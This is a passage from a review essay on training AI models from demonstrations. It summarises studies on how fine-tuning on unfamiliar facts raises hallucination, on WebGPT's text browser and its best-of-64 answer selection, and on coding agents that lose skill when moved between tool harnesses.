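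They then fine-tuned the model on sets of short questions and answers of equal size, with each set drawn from one class of facts. Training lasted either until accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, or for 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on the best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
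| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model failed almost half the questions about facts it had known best, and none of those questions had been in its training data. It learned the unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

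In another version, half the training facts were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those was 61.8%, up from 43.0% when it answered every question. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right ones from 43 to about 36. A labeller working in a text box could not have written these examples, because they depend on measuring what the model knows.

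### Guessing or forgetting

These results fit the idea that the model learned to guess, but they could also mean that learning new facts damaged its knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. They first reproduced the effect on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B. After training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model lost about 15 points of accuracy on known facts outside the training set. Training on known facts alone caused no such loss.

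Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them. They conclude that interference between similar facts is a main cause of forgetting, because a general habit of guessing should have made the codes as damaging as the names. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier outputs cut forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

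This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' results as evidence for the cloning argument but doesn't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions it could never answer. A guessing habit learned on random codes might also not carry over to real cities, because the questions look different.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also found that the damage spreads through similar wording. They taught a model invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When a reasoning task used unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with different wording but the same meaning.

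Replacing known facts of one kind, such as people's universities, with unknown ones did more harm if no known facts of that kind remained in the training set. A dataset would have this problem if, for instance, labellers had to look up every answer about drug doses but knew everything else. When almost all the training facts were unknown, putting the few known ones at the end worked better than mixing them in. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

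Some overconfidence arises in pre-training, before any labeller writes an answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports experiments in which models began to make confident false predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they had learned facts about others.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the text box itself. It uses 3,468 opening exchanges that volunteers and other contributors wrote for the Open Assistant project. A language model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3-4B-Base, the model to be trained, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

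By this measure, the model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the factual claims in the data, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the writers' knowledge the model lacked. Becker and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the answers without those claims, or replace an answer with a refusal if too little remained. After training, they asked for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

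| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own, for factual questions | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Without improbable claims | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Without claims the model could not recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The last method reduced unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000 but also halved the supported ones. Some of the rise in the supported share to 56.2% comes from refusing to write about obscure people, and the model had seen refusals in its training data. But an earlier method, shown in the third row, raised the supported share by nine points with no increase in refusals. It deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. Becker and colleagues also report that the effect appears when they vary only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data.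 Training on the model's own answers didn't help, probably because those answers contained its own mistakes.

These are good reasons to believe that training on written answers teaches a model to make some unsupported claims. It is less clear how strong the effect is in frontier models, because the experiments used small models, and fewer of the facts in the same answers will be unfamiliar to a model that can recall more.

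### A browser with ten or so commands

Instead of deleting what the model doesn't know, an interface can record how the labeller found it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built a text-based browser for this purpose and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to use it. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. The browser accepted these commands:

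| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scroll down, scroll up | Moves by one, two or three steps |
| Top, back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
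| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

Browsing also stopped when the model reached a maximum number of actions (100 in the main tests) or a maximum total length of quotes. Text that was not a valid command had no effect but counted toward the action limit. If the model had collected at least one quote, it then received the question and the quotes and wrote its answer.

Labellers worked in a graphical version of the model's text browser that showed essentially the same information and offered the same actions, with two exceptions. The model had no memory of earlier steps, so its text included a summary of past actions, which labellers did not see because they could remember what they had just done. Labellers could also scroll only one unit at a time, and software merged their repeated scrolls into commands of up to three units. As in the desktop recordings, the model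 had to choose how far to scroll before seeing what the person saw on the way.

The design puts the missing information into the observation. When a labeller looks up the footbridge, the browser records a search, a click and a quote that contains "1932", and the model can copy the date from that text. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model's false inferences from its own choices matter less when the observation reveals what the expert knew.

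### Cloning against choosing the best of 64

Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. They also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a labeller judged which of two answers to the same question was better. Fifty-six contractors provided the data, and the five most productive supplied about half of it, so the way the model searches may largely reflect the habits of a few people.

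The comparisons trained a reward model, which scores answers by how well people are likely to rate them. In the best system, the cloned policy researched and answered each question 64 times, and the system kept the highest-scoring answer. Labellers preferred this answer to a single answer from the cloned policy 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less. Labellers preferred the resulting policy's answers to the cloned policy's 58% of the time.

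On the reward scale, a lead of one point means winning 73% of comparisons, so a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, cloning alone would have needed nearly six doublings, or some 350,000 demonstrations, to match the selected answers. Part of the advantage of selection arises because the web is unpredictable. Making 64 attempts covers many more pages than making one, and the reward model is applied after those pages have been visited.

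None of this measures the effect of the interface, because all the demonstrations came from the same browser. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same questions to labellers with a text box and labellers with the browser, then train the same model on each group's demonstrations. The closest evidence concerns search at test time. GPT-3 answered 58.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly on its own and 69.5% when it also received the cloned policy's output.

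### Why the labeller trusted a page

The recording shows which passage a labeller quoted, but not why they believed it. They may have recognised the publisher, or remembered that an earlier page contradicted the page they left. The file records the visit to that earlier page, but the page's text is not available at the answering step unless the labeller quoted it.

This omission may explain some of WebGPT's errors. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions when its prompt encouraged caution. WebGPT almost always answered. It was truthful more often overall, but it sometimes relied on very poor sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that the training questions gave it too little practice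 with misleading sources.

The comparison procedure did collect some judgements of trust, asking labellers to rate how reliable the sources were and to mark how well each claim was supported. But the reward model was trained only on the final verdict about which answer was better. Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy. Labellers could also accept a claim without a source if it was common knowledge, so answers could rely on facts that most people know but the model may not.

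Newer browsing agents such as MolmoWeb learn more from software agents than from people. WebGPT used its reward model to select among finished answers at test time, whereas MolmoWeb used its judge model mostly to select which agent runs the policy would imitate. Those agents wrote out their reasoning as they browsed, so their recordings can include a stated reason for choosing one page over another, which WebGPT's recordings of people lack.

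## Coding agents moved from one tool format to another

Coding agents learn mostly from recordings of stronger models rather than people. These models work through a harness, the software that defines a model's tools, formats its observations and runs its loop, so the harness serves as the demonstration interface. The trained agent also needs a harness, which may differ from the one used for the recordings.

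### One edit in two formats

Suppose an agent has to change the number of retries in `config.py` from 3 to 5. The table shows that edit in two invented harnesses, one built around a command line and one around special-purpose tools.

| | Command line | Special-purpose tools |
|---|---|---|
| Call | `sed -i 's/retries = 3/retries = 5/' config.py` | `edit_file(path="config.py", old="retries = 3", new="retries = 5")` |
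| Reply if the edit works | Nothing | The changed line and its neighbours |
| Reply if the old text is missing | Nothing | An error message |
| How the run ends | The agent enters a `submit` command | The agent sends a message without a tool call |

Both calls produce the same file. But an agent that learned with the special-purpose tools has always received a reply showing whether its edit worked, so it may never have learned to open the file and check, as it needs to on the command line. It would also end by writing a closing message, while the command-line harness would still be waiting for `submit`. An agent moved the other way would reread files unnecessarily and then call `submit`, which doesn't exist among the special-purpose tools.

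Recording a model has one advantage over recording a person because software can save exactly the text the model received, so the recording need not have an observation gap. A gap can still arise later if the new harness gives the agent less information than the old one did.

### The same training in two harnesses

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a coding agent moves between two harnesses: mini-swe-agent, which has a minimal set of tools, and OpenHands, which has more tools and returns more structured observations. In each harness, a strong model, MiniMax-M2.5, fixed bugs from real software projects. The researchers kept about 12,000 successful trajectories per harness and trained the same smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on each set with the same settings.

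They then tested both trained models in both harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

| Harness used for training | Tested in mini-swe-agent | Tested in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The untrained model solves 22.0% of the tasks in OpenHands. After training on 12,000 demonstrations from mini-swe-agent, the model solves 19.0%. The training did not help in OpenHands, and the small drop could be due to chance.

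Training in OpenHands transferred better, with the resulting model scoring 28.0% in mini-swe-agent, while the model trained in mini-swe-agent scored 19.0% in OpenHands. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenHands has richer tools and observations, but mini-swe-agent may just be the easier harness. The two models scored 29.9 and 34.5 points lower than models trained in the harness used for testing, and the 4.6-point difference between those gaps could be chance.

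The size of the drop is less surprising given how often the format recurs in the data. The trajectories in Peng and colleagues' full dataset average 47.5 turns. At that length, 12,000 trajectories contain about 570,000 tool calls, all written in the same format. The training loss covers the wording of each call as well as the choice of action.

Coding models from other teams had the same problem. Scale-SWE produced malformed calls in every harness except its own, so it had no measurable score there. OpenSWE-32B solved 54.9% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent but only 3.6% in Kimi-CLI, a harness that none of the teams had used for training. Peng and colleagues' model, trained on demonstrations from mini-swe-agent and OpenHands, solved 64.3% and 62.1% in those two harnesses and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. The models also differ in size, tasks and teachers, so this comparison is less controlled than the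 one in the table.

Qwen3.5-397B, another of the teachers, is a strong model, but it sometimes called tools that the OpenHands harness does not have, so the researchers discarded those recordings.

### Format, context layout and control flow

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can come to depend on its harness. It can depend on the *format* of tool calls, so that more of its calls fail to parse when the format changes. It can depend on the *context layout*, the order in which the harness arranges past steps, and do worse when another harness rearranges or shortens them. It can also depend on the *control flow*, so that it plans badly when the harness doesn't prompt it to reflect or stop.

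The distinction is useful, but Huang and colleagues assert all three effects without measuring any. They write that parsing failures rise "significantly" after a change of format but give no figure.

To prevent these problems, they randomly rewrite tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates without changing what each tool does. They also run reinforcement learning in several harnesses, including mini-swe-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. Their main evaluation also uses Claude Code, so its scores are weak evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar harness.

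Huang and colleagues measured one effect of the recording format. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the software stores the conversation as text and splits it into tokens again for each request, the new tokens may not match the ones the model produced. In runs of about 200 turns, this happened in roughly 40% of samples. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by sending each request directly to the software that runs the model, bypassing the chat interface that splits the text again.

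### When training in one harness helps in another

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OPENFORGE RL*, got a more encouraging result on everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking first on successful runs by MiniMax-M2.5 and then with reinforcement learning. They trained two versions on the same tasks, one only in a harness called ZeroClaw and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The scores below are success rates on the benchmark ClawEval.

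| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training only in ZeroClaw still raised success by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three raised it by 9.5 points in OpenClaw and 20.3 in Codex, and the score in ZeroClaw also improved slightly. Yu and colleagues give no error bars, so the two smallest gains are uncertain.

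The first row also shows how much the harness affects a model's performance. The same untrained model succeeded nearly three times as often in ZeroClaw as in the other two. Researchers can add the benchmark's tools directly to ZeroClaw, but OpenClaw and Codex don't easily accept new tools. For those two, Yu and colleagues described the tools in text files, so the agent needs an extra step to use them.

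### Renaming and regrouping the tools

A team can also keep its harness and update the tools. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested this with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer. They trained models with reinforcement learning, then changed the tools and updated the prompt to describe the new ones. For example, the command for walking to a drawer took these forms:

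| Version | Call |
|---|---|
| Training | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed and regrouped | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

Models coped when tools were only renamed, but had much more trouble when 13 tools were merged into five. With the new tools, one model trained with minimal guidance succeeded in only 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any training.

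The damage depended on how much guidance the harness had given during training and testing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with a different algorithm:

| Guidance | Malformed calls after regrouping | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 81.2% | 47.8 points |
| The same, plus a list of the tools usable at each step | 75.1% | 45.2 points |
| Detailed descriptions, that list, and the object being carried | 4.3% | 17.3 points |

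Many of the malformed calls used tools that had never existed, such as `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`. Listing the usable tools at every step hardly helped. Detailed descriptions may have helped because the model had learned to consult them during training, whereas a model soon stops needing one-line descriptions if the tools never change. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. The detailed version also included what the agent was carrying, but that seems less likely to affect how it writes a call.

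This is the clearest measurement of dependence on format. It comes from small models in a simple simulated world, but a version of the experiment on a shopping benchmark gave a similar result. One model trained with little guidance fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when the tools changed.

### Training across many harnesses

If training on one fixed harness causes the problem, varying the harness during training should help. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into the system prompt, the tool interface, the observations, the management of past context, and the workflow. They made three versions of each of these five parts, which gives $3^5 = 243$ harnesses. One version of the tool interface replaced every name with a meaningless identifier and added decoy tools that did nothing.

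They chose a balanced subset, in which any version of one part appears equally often with any version of another. Two parts have $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations, so if each appears $\lambda$ times, the number of harnesses is

$$N = 9\lambda, \qquad N \ge 1 + 5(3-1) = 11$$

where the inequality is a known lower limit for such designs. Nine harnesses are too few, so the smallest number these conditions allow is 18, with each pair appearing twice.

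Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, either in one harness or across these 18. They tested both versions on office-style tasks in the original harness, in 18 unseen combinations of the same parts, and in Claude Code.

| Training | Original harness | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 34.8% | 37.6% |
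| One harness | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

Varied training barely lowered scores in the original harness. It raised them by 10.5 points in the unseen combinations, but by only 3.6 points in Claude Code. Claude Code is the harder test because the parts of the unseen combinations had already appeared separately in training.

A smaller model did better when trained on the 18 balanced harnesses than when given the same amount of training on all 243, presumably because using all 243 left too little practice with each. On average over two benchmarks, training on three harnesses that together included every version of every part worked about as well as training on 18 chosen at random.

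Training in more than one harness can also lower a model's success in the original one. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The model succeeded 49.0% of the time when trained and tested in one harness, but only 46.7% of the time in that harness when training also included Claude Code. Under their own method, the model retries a task in variants of the original harness only when all its attempts in the original have failed, and it learns from those retries. On all three of their benchmarks, models trained this way did better in the original harness than models trained only in it.

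### How much of the gain carries over

The results of Peng, Yu and Bai and their colleagues look contradictory, but they are easier to compare as shares of a possible gain:

$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{elsewhere}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{elsewhere}}$ is the score after training in a single harness other than the test harness, and $s_{\text{reference}}$ is the score after the best training each team offers for comparison. For that reference, Peng and colleagues trained in the test harness itself, Yu and colleagues trained in three harnesses including that one, and Bai and colleagues trained in the 18 varied ones.

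| Trained in | Tested in | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | OpenHands | −10% |
| ZeroClaw | Codex | 23% |
| ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | 35% |
| Bai and colleagues' original harness | Unseen combinations | 56% |
| Bai and colleagues' original harness | Claude Code | 70% |

The last figure makes the result look better than it is, because even the varied training didn't include Claude Code. Still, the order of the three results suggests that the training method may matter. Peng and colleagues trained their models only to copy demonstrations, Yu and colleagues added reinforcement learning after copying, and Bai and colleagues used only reinforcement learning. Copying penalises any departure from the recorded wording of a call, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets the task done.

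That can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues also used only reinforcement learning and their models failed badly. Rewarding success in one harness still favours calls that this harness accepts. The studies also differed in their tasks, the amount of training and how similar the harnesses were, and any of these could account for part of the pattern.

### Whether the skill is lost

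Peng and colleagues' mini-swe-agent model has the same weights when it solves 57.9% of the tasks as when it solves 19.0%, so it clearly still has the ability to fix bugs. It is unclear whether it could use that ability in OpenHands with a little help or would have to relearn much of it there.

Peng and colleagues' larger training set offers a clue. It contains about 12,000 OpenHands trajectories and 95,000 from mini-swe-agent. The model trained on all of them solved 62.1% of the tasks in OpenHands, compared with 53.5% for the model trained on OpenHands trajectories alone. So the mini-swe-agent trajectories seem to help in OpenHands once the model has also seen that format. (In MolmoWeb's mixture of human and agent data, page scrolling crowded out the alternative, perhaps because nothing in a screenshot indicated whom to copy. A coding agent's prompt describes its tools, which makes the formats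 easier to tell apart.)

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with *Harness-S* support the same conclusion. The model solved more tasks when it tried each one once in each of several variants of a harness than when it made the same number of attempts in the original. It could evidently do some tasks that it kept failing in the original harness.

Translation software would test this more directly. The mini-swe-agent model would keep writing its usual calls, and the software would convert them for OpenHands and convert the replies back. Suppose that translating the calls raised the model's score from 19% to 40%, that also translating the replies and the layout of past steps raised it to 50%, and that matching the stopping rule raised it to 57%. This would mean the model had kept nearly all of its skill, and the three gains would roughly measure the three kinds of dependence that Huang and colleagues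 describe. If the score stayed near 19%, the main cause would be something other than the format.

Another test is to retrain the model briefly in the new harness. If it improves much faster than an untrained model given the same amount of practice, it has kept something useful from its earlier training. Kim and colleagues ran part of this test with a 3-billion-parameter model trained with one-line tool descriptions. When they switched it to the most detailed guidance, it succeeded in 67.6% of tasks, which rose to 75.9% after further training with 20% of the original training budget. A model trained with the detailed guidance from the start reached 82.1%. The experiment changed the guidance but kept the tool format, so recovery from a change of format might be faster or slower.

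### What translation can repair

Changing a tool format is like changing a robot's commands from absolute to relative. The demonstrated behaviour stays the same, but the policy's results can change a great deal. Software can often convert the recordings afterwards. For example, it can turn the `sed` command at the start of this section into an `edit_file` call and check that both produce the same file. Engineers could therefore record a task once and train on it in several formats.

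A coding agent's prompt can explain its tools, whereas robot policies usually have no written description of their action space. In principle, this explanation lets the agent adapt to different tools without retraining. However, Kim and colleagues found that an agent trained with a single set of tools may ignore the explanation.

Translating a recording into a new tool format also can't add a decision that the demonstrator never made. Suppose a harness cuts test output off after 50 lines, and the message that identifies the faulty function is on line 80. The demonstrator doesn't see it, guesses, and edits the wrong file. Engineers can rerun the test and add the full output to the recording, but the recorded action is still the wrong edit. A policy trained on that recording would learn to edit the wrong file even when the output identifies the faulty function.
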